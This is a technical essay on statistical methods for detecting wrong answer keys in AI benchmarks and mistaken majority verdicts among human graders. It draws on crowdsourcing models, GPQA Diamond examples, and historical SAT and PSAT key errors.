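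The advice for every size assumes one main ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, treats the number of underlying abilities as an open question. That is wise for any collection that mixes unlike tasks, because a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may not be the best at answering chemistry questions. For such collections, Hardy and colleagues advise computing their index separately for each topic. Truong and colleagues' pairwise correlations also need to be computed separately for each topic.

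Few teams can afford to run 60 models on a benchmark just to check its answer key, but they may not have to, because public collections of item-level results are growing. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format and repository for these results, and Land and Bikel have deposited their models' answers there. An auditor can rerun the ranking when new models appear without collecting the old answers again.

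Items that every model misses need to be added to the queue by hand. Their columns contain only zeros, so correlations and fitted curves give no information about them. Land and Bikel set aside 27 items that all the generative models had missed, and read each one.

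## Finding outputs on which a grader majority may be wrong when there is no answer key

Every ranking in the last section used a recorded answer key, which graded AI outputs usually lack. An analyst can still build the same table, with each AI output as an item and each verdict, such as "accept" or "reject", as an option. But the analyst can't count a grader's right answers without a key, so they need another measure of each grader's ability. They can then look for outputs on which able graders and typical graders disagree.

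### Scoring the graders

The best way to measure a grader's accuracy is with anchor items, outputs whose correct verdicts someone has established without asking the panel, for example by running the code or looking up the drug dose. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, call them control questions and describe their use on platforms where strangers label data for small payments. Workers answer some in a quiz before they start and others mixed unannounced into the ordinary questions. Platforms typically discard every answer from a worker who does badly and pay others to redo the work. Someone looking for majority errors can instead keep a weak grader's verdicts in the table and give them a small weight.

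The anchors must include some outputs that typical graders get wrong. Otherwise, typical graders will score nearly as well as specialists, and the scores won't separate the two groups.

Credentials are quicker to check, but they are a rough guide. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions from the previous section. The figure rises to 74% without the questions that the experts later identified as flawed. Credentials are a sensible way to choose whom to invite, but how much each person's verdict counts should depend on anchors.

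The easiest measure is agreement with the rest of the panel. Jin and colleagues describe a family of methods that rate an answer higher when more workers give it, and rate a worker higher for giving more good answers. *A Study of Unsupervised Adaptive Crowdsourcing* (2011) analyses a system of this kind and treats as an open question whether a worker's agreement with the majority is desirable, since that depends on how reliable the majority is.

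Suppose a panel grades 20 outputs, and most of its members share a misconception that makes them grade five outputs wrong. A specialist who grades all 20 correctly agrees with the majority on 15. A typical grader gets the same five wrong and makes one other mistake, so is right on 14 but agrees with the majority on 19, because the five shared mistakes count as agreement. Ranking graders by agreement therefore puts the typical grader, at 95%, above the specialist, at 75%.

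Leaving each grader's own vote out of the majority, as a rest score leaves out the item, does not help, because the specialist's low score comes from the other graders' votes.

### A panel of twelve

With anchor scores, the analyst can weigh the verdicts. Suppose nine of twelve graders accept an output and three reject it. The nine were right on 62% of the anchors and the three on 90%. If a grader is right with probability p, and is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, their verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each verdict gets the weight

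$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight is 0.49 for a grader with accuracy 0.62 and 2.20 for a grader with accuracy 0.90. The nine acceptances add up to 4.4 and the three rejections to 6.6, so the weighted vote favors rejection. The difference of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about 9 to 1 that the output should be rejected.

Those odds hold only if good and bad outputs are equally common. If 90% of the outputs are acceptable, the odds before anyone votes are 9 to 1 that an output is acceptable, which cancels the odds from the votes. The twelve verdicts then don't settle whether the output is acceptable, although nine of them are "accept".

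They also assume that the graders err independently. If they don't, the larger group loses more. By the variance formula in the first section, nine graders whose correctness has a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and three are worth about 1.9. Scaling the totals down accordingly gives roughly 1.3 against 4.1. (Specialists can share errors too, as the next section discusses.)

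The best graders can also end up in the minority by chance. There are 220 ways to choose three graders from twelve, so if dissent had nothing to do with ability, the three dissenters would be the three best graders once in 220 times. That is about 4.5 false flags per 1,000 outputs that split nine to three. The rate rises quickly when fewer graders dissent.

| Dissenters | Chance that the three best graders are all among them | False flags per 1,000 such outputs |
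|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 220 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 55 | 18 |
| 5 | 1 in 22 | 45 |

If the analyst loosens the rule to flag a nine-to-three split whenever at least two of the dissenters are among the three best graders, chance alone produces 127 flags per 1,000 such splits.

The analyst can use these rates to check the whole batch. If 1,000 outputs split nine to three and the three best graders are the dissenters on 30 of them, chance accounts for only about five. The excess shows that these graders judge differently from the others, but it doesn't prove they are right, because they may all work at one clinic with a stricter house rule.

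### How sure the analyst can be of the 0.90

An accuracy of 0.90 might rest on 18 right answers out of 20 anchors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.97. At 0.70, each rejection has a weight of only 0.85, so the three specialists' rejections add up to 2.5 and the majority prevails. The break-even accuracy is about 0.81. A grader would need roughly 80 anchors with 72 right to push the lower end of the interval above that. The result also depends on the accuracy of the nine. If it were 0.68 instead of 0.62, their total would exceed the 6.6 that the specialists have at an accuracy of 0.90.

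If the analyst picked the three graders because they had the highest anchor scores, some of their success is luck. Even if all twelve graders had the same true accuracy of 69%, the panel's average, and each graded 20 anchors, the top three would still average about 81%.

One remedy is to choose the strong graders on half of the anchors and measure their accuracy on the other half. Another is to pull each grader's estimated accuracy towards the panel's average, for instance by adding ten imaginary anchors to each record, 69% of them graded correctly. This lowers the three graders' accuracy from 0.90 to 0.83 and raises the nine graders' from 0.62 to 0.64. The totals become 5.3 for accepting and 4.8 for rejecting, so the majority narrowly wins. With only 20 anchors per grader, these totals are too uncertain to show whether the majority is right, so the nine-to-three output is worth sending to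 a specialist.

### Lenient graders

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a grader makes. If nearly all the anchors are good outputs, a grader who accepts everything will have high accuracy, like the classifier that always answered "liver patient". *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in crowdsourcing, where the rare labels are often the ones that matter most.

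The solution is to include enough bad outputs among the anchors to estimate how often each grader accepts good outputs and how often they reject bad ones. The weight of a verdict is the natural log of the probability that the grader gives it to a bad output divided by the probability that they give it to a good one. Positive weights favor "bad" and negative weights favor "good". For a grader who accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 40% of bad ones, a rejection has a weight of ln(0.40/0.05) = 2.1 and an acceptance has a weight of ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.5, so this lenient grader's rejections are much stronger evidence than their acceptances. A grader who accepts everything gets a weight of zero.

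Singer and colleagues also work out when a plain majority can be trusted on each kind of item. In the worst case, non-specialists are nearly always wrong about bad outputs. If specialists are right 90% of the time, they must then make up more than 56% of the panel for the majority to be trusted, so three specialists on a panel of twelve (25%) would be too few.

### Estimating answers and abilities together

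Anchors cost money, and several well-known methods try to do without them. The oldest is the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each grader a confusion matrix, a small table with the chance of each verdict for each true answer. The estimation goes round in a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to each item, usually from the shares of the vote.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with those guesses to fill in that grader's matrix.
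3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For an item on which grader i gave the verdict vᵢ, step 3 uses

$$P(\text{truth}=k\mid \text{votes})\;\propto\;P(k)\prod_i \pi_i(k,v_i),$$

where πᵢ(k, v) is the chance that grader i gives verdict v when the truth is k. With two verdicts and one accuracy figure per grader, this is the weighted vote from the panel of twelve. The difference lies in where the accuracies come from.

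The table applies this method to nine typical graders and three specialists who judge the 20 outputs described earlier. It compares the weights after the first pass, when the guesses are still the majority's verdicts, with the weights from true accuracy. Everyone's record includes one added right answer and one added wrong answer, so that a perfect score doesn't produce an infinite weight. The last two columns give the totals on an output affected by the misconception, which the nine accept and the three reject.

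| Accuracy measured against | Typical grader | Specialist | Total for accepting | Total for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| The majority | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20.7 | 2.9 |

The second row makes "accept" a near certainty, so the next round begins with the same guesses and nothing changes.

A better starting point would not fix the method, because the wrong solution fits the votes better. With one accuracy figure per grader, the log-likelihood of the votes is about −69 if the majority is right on all 20 outputs and −110 if the specialists are. The method assumes that graders err independently given the truth. Under that assumption, nine people are very unlikely to make the same five mistakes, so the votes fit better if those five verdicts are treated as correct.

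Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, suggest fixing the answers to items whose truth is known and estimating everything else. In this example, the analyst would have to supply the true verdicts for four of the five affected outputs before the correct solution fitted better than the wrong one, because the many ordinary outputs on which everyone is right make typical graders appear reliable. It is safer to estimate graders' abilities from the items with known answers alone and then hold them fixed, as Land and Bikel held their models' abilities fixed when they fitted each benchmark item.

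### What GLAD cannot represent

Whitehill and colleagues' model is GLAD, which served as a baseline in the previous section. It adds a difficulty to each item. The chance that a grader of ability α judges an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}},$$

where β is large for an easy item and close to zero for a hard one. On 160 photographs of smiles that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled as genuine or merely social, GLAD matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 125 and majority voting on 115. Results elsewhere vary. Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, compared GLAD with choosing the most frequent label on seven data sets, and the change in accuracy ran from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 8.2.

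GLAD requires β to be positive. Ability α can be negative, which describes a grader who systematically inverts the labels, and GLAD handles such graders well by reversing their votes. But if a grader's ability is positive, αβ cannot be negative, so the chance of a correct verdict is at least one half, even on the hardest items. GLAD therefore cannot represent an item that leads 80% of able graders to the same wrong verdict. When that happens, the fit records the majority verdict as the true one.

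Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025), in *CleanPatrick*, dropped the restriction. They collected 496,377 yes-or-no judgments from 933 medical crowd workers about a set of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. The workers marked images that did not belong, near duplicates, and diagnoses that were clearly wrong. In their version the chance of a "yes" is 1/(1+e^(−cb)), where c is the worker's ability and b is a value for the item that may be negative. A positive b means the answer is yes and a negative b means it is no. The further b is from zero, the easier the item is.

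Signed values don't remove GLAD's blind spot, because the sign of b shows which way the able workers lean and is wrong when an item misleads them. An analyst can still use signed values to find majority errors by listing the items on which the sign of b disagrees with the majority. For the nine-to-three output, with the graders' abilities set from their anchor scores and "accept" counted as positive, the best-fitting b is about −0.27, which indicates a hard item whose answer is "reject".

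A model can also subtract difficulty from ability, as item response theory does. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) does this in a model that includes Dawid and Skene's as a special case. In its simplest version, which uses the Rasch formula from the previous section, a typical grader from the panel of twelve has a 33% chance of being right on an item with a difficulty of 1.2, and a specialist has a 73% chance. The model can therefore represent a popular misconception, which GLAD's formula can't, and it leads to quite different conclusions from the same twelve verdicts.

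| Treatment of difficulty | Probability that the output should be rejected |
|---|---|
| Ignore it and add up log-odds weights | 90% |
| Multiply ability by a signed item value, as in CleanPatrick | 73% |
| Subtract difficulty from ability, as in Han and colleagues' model | over 99% |

All three rows assume known abilities, independent errors, and equal numbers of good and bad outputs. The last row also assumes that difficulties follow a standard normal distribution. The subtracting model assumes that stronger graders do better on every item. Under that assumption, nine mistakes by typical graders are normal on a hard item, but three mistakes by specialists are unusual however hard the item is. A result of "99%" from such a model comes mostly from that assumption.

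Han and colleagues found that models with a difficulty term fitted two data sets better than Dawid and Skene's model. In one, five dentists read about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay, and in the other, nearly 200 online workers judged about 3,000 pairs of sentences. But Han and colleagues measured how well each model reproduced and predicted the ratings, and a model can predict ratings well while reproducing the raters' mistakes. They also restricted the model so that no rater could be worse than chance overall, which removes the same sign ambiguity found in the two-parameter model. Gröger and colleagues need a similar assumption, that most workers are not adversarial.

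### Finding experts without anchors

If most graders are weak and their mistakes scatter, the few strong ones can be recognised by their agreement with one another. *Hyper Questions* (Li, Baba and Kashima, 2017) uses this idea by joining several questions into one. A grader's answer to a five-question hyper question is their string of five answers, and the string with the most votes wins. Two people who guess among five options will match on one question a fifth of the time, but on all five only about once in 3,000 times. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time will both give the correct string 35% of the time. The method shuffles the questions repeatedly to form many hyper questions, turns each winning string back into a vote on its five questions, and counts those votes.

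Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi (2019), in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing*, look for the experts directly. They count the questions on which each pair of workers gave the same answer, and calculate how unlikely that count would be at the crowd's average rate of agreement. Less likely counts give the pair a stronger link. They then remove the worker with the weakest total links, recalculate, and repeat until one worker is left. The "expert core" is the group, out of all those stages, whose weakest member had the strongest total links. A simpler rule, Top-2, starts from the last pair left and accepts any answer they share. If they differ, it adds the next most reliable worker, one at a time, until two people agree.

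They tested the methods on six quizzes of specialised knowledge that Li and colleagues had collected. The table gives the share of questions each method answered correctly.

| Quiz | Workers | Questions | Best single worker | Majority | GLAD | Hyper questions | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 50 | 24 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| English | 63 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
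| IT | 36 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Medicine | 45 | 36 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pokémon | 55 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Science | 111 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The majority averages 62% correct and Top-2 averages 85%. On the science quiz, Top-2 gets 18 of 20 questions right and the majority gets 11. Both methods use the same answers and no key. The quizzes are short, so a difference of one or two questions between methods means little, but the gap between Top-2 and the majority is too consistent to be luck.

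GLAD gained less than hyper questions did on most of these quizzes, and on two it did worse than the majority. Kawase and colleagues explain that most such methods implicitly strengthen the majority's answers.

The theory behind the method assumes that non-experts answer at random. Graders who share a misconception don't, so the method can go badly wrong. In the earlier example with nine typical graders and three specialists, any two specialists agree on all 20 outputs, any two typical graders agree on 18 (if their slips fall on different outputs), and a specialist agrees with a typical grader on 14. The specialists have the strongest individual links, but there are only three of them, so each has a weaker total than a typical grader. The procedure therefore removes the specialists first and returns the nine typical graders as the expert core. Hyper questions fail in the same way, because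 most of the nine give the same wrong string of answers whenever a hyper question includes one of the affected outputs.

Agreement is also less informative when there are only two verdicts. By Kawase and colleagues' formula, two experts who are each right 80% of the time agree on 65% of five-option questions, compared with 20% for pairs that include a guesser. With two options, the figures are 68% and 50%. An analyst can recover some of this gap by asking graders to say what is wrong with an output, or where, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Two graders are much less likely to reject a summary for the same wrong date by chance than to both reject it.

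These methods are better suited to finding groups of graders than to finding experts. If the links show two clusters that disagree on a particular kind of output, the analyst can write a few anchors of that kind and give them to both clusters.

### Where crowds and specialists part

Crowds are good enough for many kinds of judgment. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) gathered thousands of judgments from online workers on whether public statements were true, and found that they often agreed with professional fact-checkers. How experienced the workers were and when they made their judgments affected the quality. He also notes that people may perceive a statement differently if it is recent or concerns personal or sensitive matters.

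Gröger and colleagues had the same crowd do easy and hard tasks on the same skin photographs. Three dermatologists, each with over five years of practice, also judged 400 samples for each task. The crowd matched the dermatologists' majority on 96% of the samples for images that didn't belong and for near duplicates, but on only 67% for wrong diagnoses. Clear instructions are enough for someone to recognise a photograph of laboratory equipment, but not the wrong name for a rash, which takes medical training.

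The model estimated that 8.4% of its verdicts on wrong diagnoses were mistaken, but a third of the checked ones differed from the dermatologists' verdicts. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the researchers drew the checked samples evenly across the range of model probabilities and so included many doubtful ones. The dermatologists also disagreed among themselves about wrong diagnoses, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For near duplicates it was 0.91. Still, a model's estimate of its own error rate is based on how much the workers disagree, so it leaves out mistakes they share.

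The makers of the GPQA Diamond benchmark used this kind of gap to select its questions. They started with 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts had written to be hard to look up. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. The makers kept the 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on them when the benchmark came out, against 25% for guessing. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that later models have improved substantially.

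The selection rule carries over to grading, where an analyst can search for outputs on which at least two specialists, working separately, give the same verdict and most typical graders give a different one. The rule is weaker here than in GPQA, where experts had to match the question writer's answer as well as each other. Two people guessing among four options would both pick the recorded answer once in 16 times, but two people guessing between "accept" and "reject" would agree half the time. So it is worth adding a third specialist or requiring a reason for each rejection.

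Figures from such a set can't show how often majorities are wrong in general. Most non-experts are wrong on every Diamond question because the makers left out the questions that most of them got right. If an analyst builds all the anchors this way, a grader who always rejects the majority verdict would score 100% on them. Mixing in ordinary outputs, on which the majority is right, prevents that.

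### Outputs with no single right verdict

All the methods above assume that each output has one correct verdict, but some verdicts are partly matters of taste. Jin and colleagues give the example of judging whether a picture shows someone in fashionable clothes. People can reasonably disagree about whether the clothes are fashionable, but not about a picture with no person in it. Whether a chatbot's reply is "helpful" or "too blunt" is often partly a matter of taste too.

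Fedorova and colleagues show what happens when a model ignores the possibility that people honestly disagree about an item. Suppose 210 workers, each right 80% of the time, label an item, and 110 choose one label while 100 choose the other. If one label must be correct, the ten-vote lead makes the first label right with a probability of more than 0.999999. But then 100 workers made a mistake, when the expected number is 42. If the item instead draws different honest answers from different people, the best estimate is that 54% of people would honestly choose the first label, which is much easier to believe.

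They rebuilt three models, including GLAD, to allow for such items. The rebuilt GLAD gave better-calibrated probabilities than the original on five of seven data sets, as measured by log-loss. A quicker check is to see whether the specialists agree with one another. If two reject an output and one accepts it, the dispute may be about taste or an unclear instruction, and rewording the question to the graders could help more than ruling on the output.

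### Ratings instead of verdicts

Graders often give a score, say from 1 to 10, instead of accepting or rejecting. The same comparison works, with a few changes:

1. Have every grader rate the anchors, which need agreed scores from all parts of the scale.
2. Work out each grader's bias, the average amount by which their ratings exceed the agreed scores, and subtract it from all their ratings.
3. Measure the spread (standard deviation) of the errors that remain. This replaces accuracy as the measure of ability, and a smaller spread means a better grader.
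4. For each output, compare the average rating from the strong graders with the average from the typical ones.

Anchors need to cover the whole scale because some graders give nearly everything a 7. Such a grader will look accurate if most anchors deserve a 7.

The gap between the two averages needs a yardstick. If the typical graders (T) and the strong graders (S) number n_T and n_S, with error spreads s_T and s_S, the gap in standard errors is

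$$z=\frac{\bar x_T-\bar x_S}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_S^2/n_S}}.$$

Suppose nine typical graders with a standard deviation of 2 points give an answer an average of 8, and three strong graders with a standard deviation of 1 point give it an average of 4. The standard error of the gap is 0.88 and z is 4.5. If the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 1.43 and z falls to 2.8. A gap this large in that direction would occur by chance about 2.6 times in 1,000 outputs, so on a large batch the analyst should rank outputs by z rather than treat 2.8 as proof.

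The plain average of the twelve ratings is 7.0. Weighting each rating by the inverse of the grader's squared spread lowers the average to 5.7, which matches neither group's opinion. The weighted average is mainly useful for ordering the queue. If the pass mark is 6, this output passes on the plain average and fails on the weighted one, so it should come earlier in the queue than an output with the same z whose averages both pass or both fail.

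The anchors are as necessary here as for verdicts. Jin and colleagues describe truth discovery methods that estimate the true score and the graders' weights together by minimizing the weighted distances between the ratings and the estimated truth. Graders near the consensus therefore get the most weight. In the example, the three graders who gave a 4 would look like the worst on the panel for that output.

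## False alarms, and shared errors that no statistic shows

Item analysis can put an item with a correct key at the top of a review queue and leave an item with a wrong key off it. Both errors usually happen because strong respondents choose a wrong answer, and collecting more answers from similar respondents doesn't correct either error.

### Six flagged questions from GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a good place to look for false alarms because it includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly. Land and Bikel used 165 of its questions and treated all the keys as correct, because people outside the field can't reliably judge them. Their score is positive when a falling curve fits the models' answers better than a rising one, and it was positive for six of the questions.

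| Score | What the question asks | Key | Most popular rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.136 | What to do before simulating how a molecule with several forms binds to its target | Combine computer predictions with laboratory binding tests | Analyse all the forms and prioritise the likeliest |
| 0.100 | Which of four genomics pitfalls most often cause errors that are hard to spot | Two of the four | The same two and a mix-up in chromosome names |
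| 0.053 | The ratio of silicon atoms in the outer layers of two stars | About 12.6 | About 3.9 |
| 0.016 | Which of four molecules has a particular symmetry | A large molecule of fused rings | Triisopropyl borate |
| 0.011 | What appears first under the microscope in a mouse embryo experiment | A red signal in the cytoplasm | A green signal in the same place as the red |
| 0.004 | The product of a Cope rearrangement, a chemical reaction | A compound of two joined rings | The same rings with one double bond elsewhere |

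These flags differ a lot in strength. The score is an average over the models, so multiplying it by 114 and taking the exponential gives how many times as probable the falling curve makes the whole column of answers as the rising curve does. This ratio is only 1.6 for the Cope question. It is over five million for the question at the top of the table, though allowing for models that make the same mistakes would shrink it a great deal.

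Land and Bikel see a common pattern in the six, in which weaker models answer almost at random while stronger ones converge on a plausible distractor, as on the invented trap item. GPQA's writers designed their distractors to attract non-experts in the same way.

Such questions seem to raise more flags than ordinary ones. The score was positive for 3.6% of the GPQA questions but only 0.4% of the multiple-choice questions from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. That could mean that hard distractors cause false alarms or that GPQA has more wrong keys than people assume. Nobody in the study rechecked the six keys. (Only one of them made the top 200, but that is weak evidence of clean keys, since a random order would put just one or two there.)

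### Why the answers cannot settle it

As the invented trap item showed, a wrong key and a distractor that fools strong respondents can produce the same answers. When the answers are equally probable under both explanations, they don't make either one more likely than it was before.

The share of such patterns caused by wrong keys then depends on how common each cause is in the benchmark. If 5% of the keys are wrong and 1% of the items are traps, wrong keys cause about 83% of the patterns. If 0.5% of the keys are wrong and 2% of the items are traps, they cause 20%. A preference benchmark that keys its items by a mechanical rule is probably closer to the first case, and GPQA to the second. The 95% precision that Land and Bikel measured over all their benchmarks therefore doesn't carry over to a small set that experts have checked.

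Comparing the scores of two real items would not reveal that the second has a wrong key. The genomics question scored 0.100, and a GSM8K question scored 0.105. The GSM8K question asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. Multiplying gives 240, which isn't among the options. The key is 150, as though Nancy ate only one a day.

### Evidence from outside the table

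Sometimes a proof or a calculation is enough to check the key. A chemist can work out the Cope question on paper, for example. In a Cope rearrangement, a chain of six atoms with a double bond at each end breaks its middle bond, joins its two ends together, and moves both double bonds inward. Following these steps from the starting molecule puts the new carbon–carbon double bond between positions 5 and 6 of the product, which matches the key. The rival answer has it between positions 7 and 7a, which the rearrangement alone can't produce, so the key is right and the flag was a false alarm.

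The question about the stars may be the opposite case. Its two popular answers differ by a factor of about 3.2, or half a unit on the logarithmic scale that astronomers use for abundances. The question gives abundance offsets for the stars and the Sun's iron and magnesium values. If the offsets are relative to the Sun, as astronomers' usually are, the Sun's values cancel out of the ratio, and leaving them in makes the answer wrong by a constant factor. That mistake could produce a half-unit gap, so an astronomer should check the key against the full wording.

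An experiment could answer the mouse embryo question, which asks what a person would see. No experiment will show as clearly which genomics errors are hardest to spot, so a specialist has to give reasons for an answer. One reason might be that a mix-up in chromosome names often returns an empty result and is therefore easy to notice. Other specialists may disagree, and then the item has no single right answer.

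Outside evidence is also needed because the key and the rival answer can both be wrong. One flagged item in JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, is about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along the curve y = 180 − x²/45 before it lands. The key marks a reply that gives 198.7 metres as better than one that gives 202.7, but integrating along the curve gives 209.1. Land and Bikel traced the mistake to MMLU-Pro, whose makers had turned a textbook problem into a ten-option question and recorded the wrong letter. JudgeBench then copied the key. Two benchmarks having the same key is not evidence that it is right if one copied it from the other.

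A flag can also mean that the key is right but another option is equally right. Sixteen MATH items scored above 0.05, and in all of them two options gave the same answer in different notation. In one, the only difference was a space in the formula's code. In a GSM8K item about hiring a carriage, the first paid hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours the key is $75, which charges $30 for each later hour, but 107 of 134 models chose $105, which doubles the price every hour. Whether that majority is wrong depends on how the wording is read, not on arithmetic.

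### A wrong key that 830,000 students did not reveal

In October 1980 the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college admission test, included a question about two pyramids, one with a triangular base and the other with a square base. All the faces except the square were equilateral triangles of the same size. The question asked how many exposed faces the new solid would have if a face of one pyramid were placed exactly on a face of the other. The options ran from five to nine, and the key was seven. The two pyramids have nine faces in all, and joining them hides two.

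Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. According to TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, he had 48 of the 50 questions marked right and built a model to prove his answer. A short calculation confirms it. Neighbouring faces of the triangular pyramid meet at an angle whose cosine is 1/3, about 70.5°. Neighbouring triangles on the square pyramid meet at an angle whose cosine is −1/3, about 109.5°. These angles add up to 180°, so at two edges of the join, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other. Each of these two pairs forms a single face, which reduces the seven exposed faces to five.

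The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which administered the test, accepted his answer. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that ETS changed almost 250,000 of the 830,000 scores. *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, on the website Math Lair, gives the number as 240,000.

Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined the answers of almost 830,000 students and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake. With that many students, the standard error on an option's share would have been about 0.05 percentage points, so the sample was not too small.

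The students whose scores rose had presumably chosen five, so roughly three in ten seem to have chosen the correct answer. But the strongest students can't have clearly favored five, or the analysis would have shown something. Perhaps some students reached five by miscounting, while many strong ones did the subtraction that the question's writers expected. If 30%, 55% and 85% of the bottom, middle and top thirds choose the key, the item has the same statistics as the healthy item in the distractor section, whether or not the key is correct.

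Lowen's high score alone was weak evidence of an error in the key, because many other strong students must have lost a point on one question or another. He stood out because he could show why his answer was right. He also needed to see the question and its key again. Math Lair credits a New York law, passed less than two years earlier, that required publishers of admission tests to let test-takers obtain the questions and keys.

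After ETS changed the key, Lawrence Denenberg, a graduate student at Harvard, placed one pyramid inside the other and got eight, which was also an option. An ETS spokesman agreed this was correct, but ETS did not revise the scores again.

A missing correct option is even harder to detect. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) describes how three New York students separately proved that a mathematics question on the May 1982 SAT, about one circle rolling around another, had no correct answer among its options. When a circle rolls once around another with three times its radius, it turns four times as seen by a bystander but three times as measured from the line joining the two centres. In *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983) studied the answers of more than 100,000 students and two small experiments with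 a physical model, and found that the question could be considered ambiguous because it did not specify a frame of reference.

The apples question also lacked its correct option, yet the score flagged it, probably because strong models didn't choose its key. No careful reading of the apples problem leads to 150, whereas three is a natural answer to the circle problem.

### Items on which every model agrees

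When every respondent gets the same mark on an item, only reading the item can show whether its key is wrong. Of the 27 items that every generative model had missed, 22 had a wrong key according to Land and Bikel's notes, and the other five were matters of taste or convention. Fifteen of the 27 came from the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, whose keys favour very short replies. For a question about how to make escargot, the keyed answer is a one-sentence summary rather than a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. Another four are versions of a problem that asks for 1 + 2/(3 + 4/5) as a fraction. In all four, the preferred reply miscopies the expression in its first line but still gives the correct result, 29/19, while the rejected reply copies it correctly.

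This record of 27 out of 27 is unlikely to hold everywhere. All the items came from preference benchmarks, where most items offer only two replies, so random guessing would match the key half the time. On an unsolved or very difficult science question, every model might be wrong even though the key is right.

Items get much less attention when all the models agree with the key than when they all disagree with it. The models agreed with the key on all but 27 of the 1,685 items that the researchers removed because the models were unanimous. Many of these are clear-cut safety questions, and most of their keys are probably correct. But if the models and the key share an error on any of them, no index can show it.

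The danger is greatest when the key came from a model. In one part of RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark, two AI judges separately labelled replies as accurate or inaccurate, and the makers kept the replies on which the judges agreed. The score still flagged 37 of those 380 items because other models disagreed with the key, so agreement between two judges didn't guarantee a sound key. To learn about the unflagged items, specialists have to read a random sample of them. If they read 100 and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged items are faulty.

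### What a panel of similar models is worth

When strong models agree on an answer other than the key, their agreement is strong evidence against the key only if their mistakes are independent, and often they aren't. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both miss a question, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture. They counted only questions that both models had missed, so that two good models wouldn't look alike merely because both were usually right. The results were similar when they measured agreement on all questions, or on questions that at least one of the models had missed.

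This measure is limited because it treats all wrong answers as equal. Some distractors are nearer the truth, and better models may choose them more often without having copied from one another. The cause hardly matters to an analyst, because the models choose the same distractor either way.

Kim and colleagues measured 60% agreement between pairs of models on MMLU, which makes agreement much weaker evidence of a wrong key. Suppose five strong models all miss a sound four-option item. If each picked a distractor at random, all five would choose the same one about once in 81 times. Now suppose that all five choose the same distractor on 40% of such items and pick at random on the rest. Pairs then agree 60% of the time, as measured, and all five agree about 41% of the time. If strong models nearly always agree when a key is wrong, their agreement raises the odds of a wrong key by a factor of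 about 2.4, compared with 81 if their errors were independent. The true factor is probably somewhat higher, since part of the 60% comes from MMLU items whose keys are wrong.

Shared errors also reduce the effective size of the panel used to measure discrimination. Suppose 114 models belong to 12 families, the members of each family are about equally able, and their lapses on any given item have a correlation of 0.3. The panel is then about as informative as 32 unrelated models, and the standard error for an item's discrimination near zero is 0.18 instead of 0.09. A sound item with no true correlation would show −0.20 or lower by chance about one time in eight, compared with one in 60 under the usual formula.

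Removing near-copies helps only in part. After Land and Bikel excluded pairs with a correlation of 0.8 or more, the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Some of that correlation is harmless, because even unrelated models tend to get the same easy items right. A stricter cut-off would also remove models that are similar for legitimate reasons, such as two that answer nearly everything correctly.

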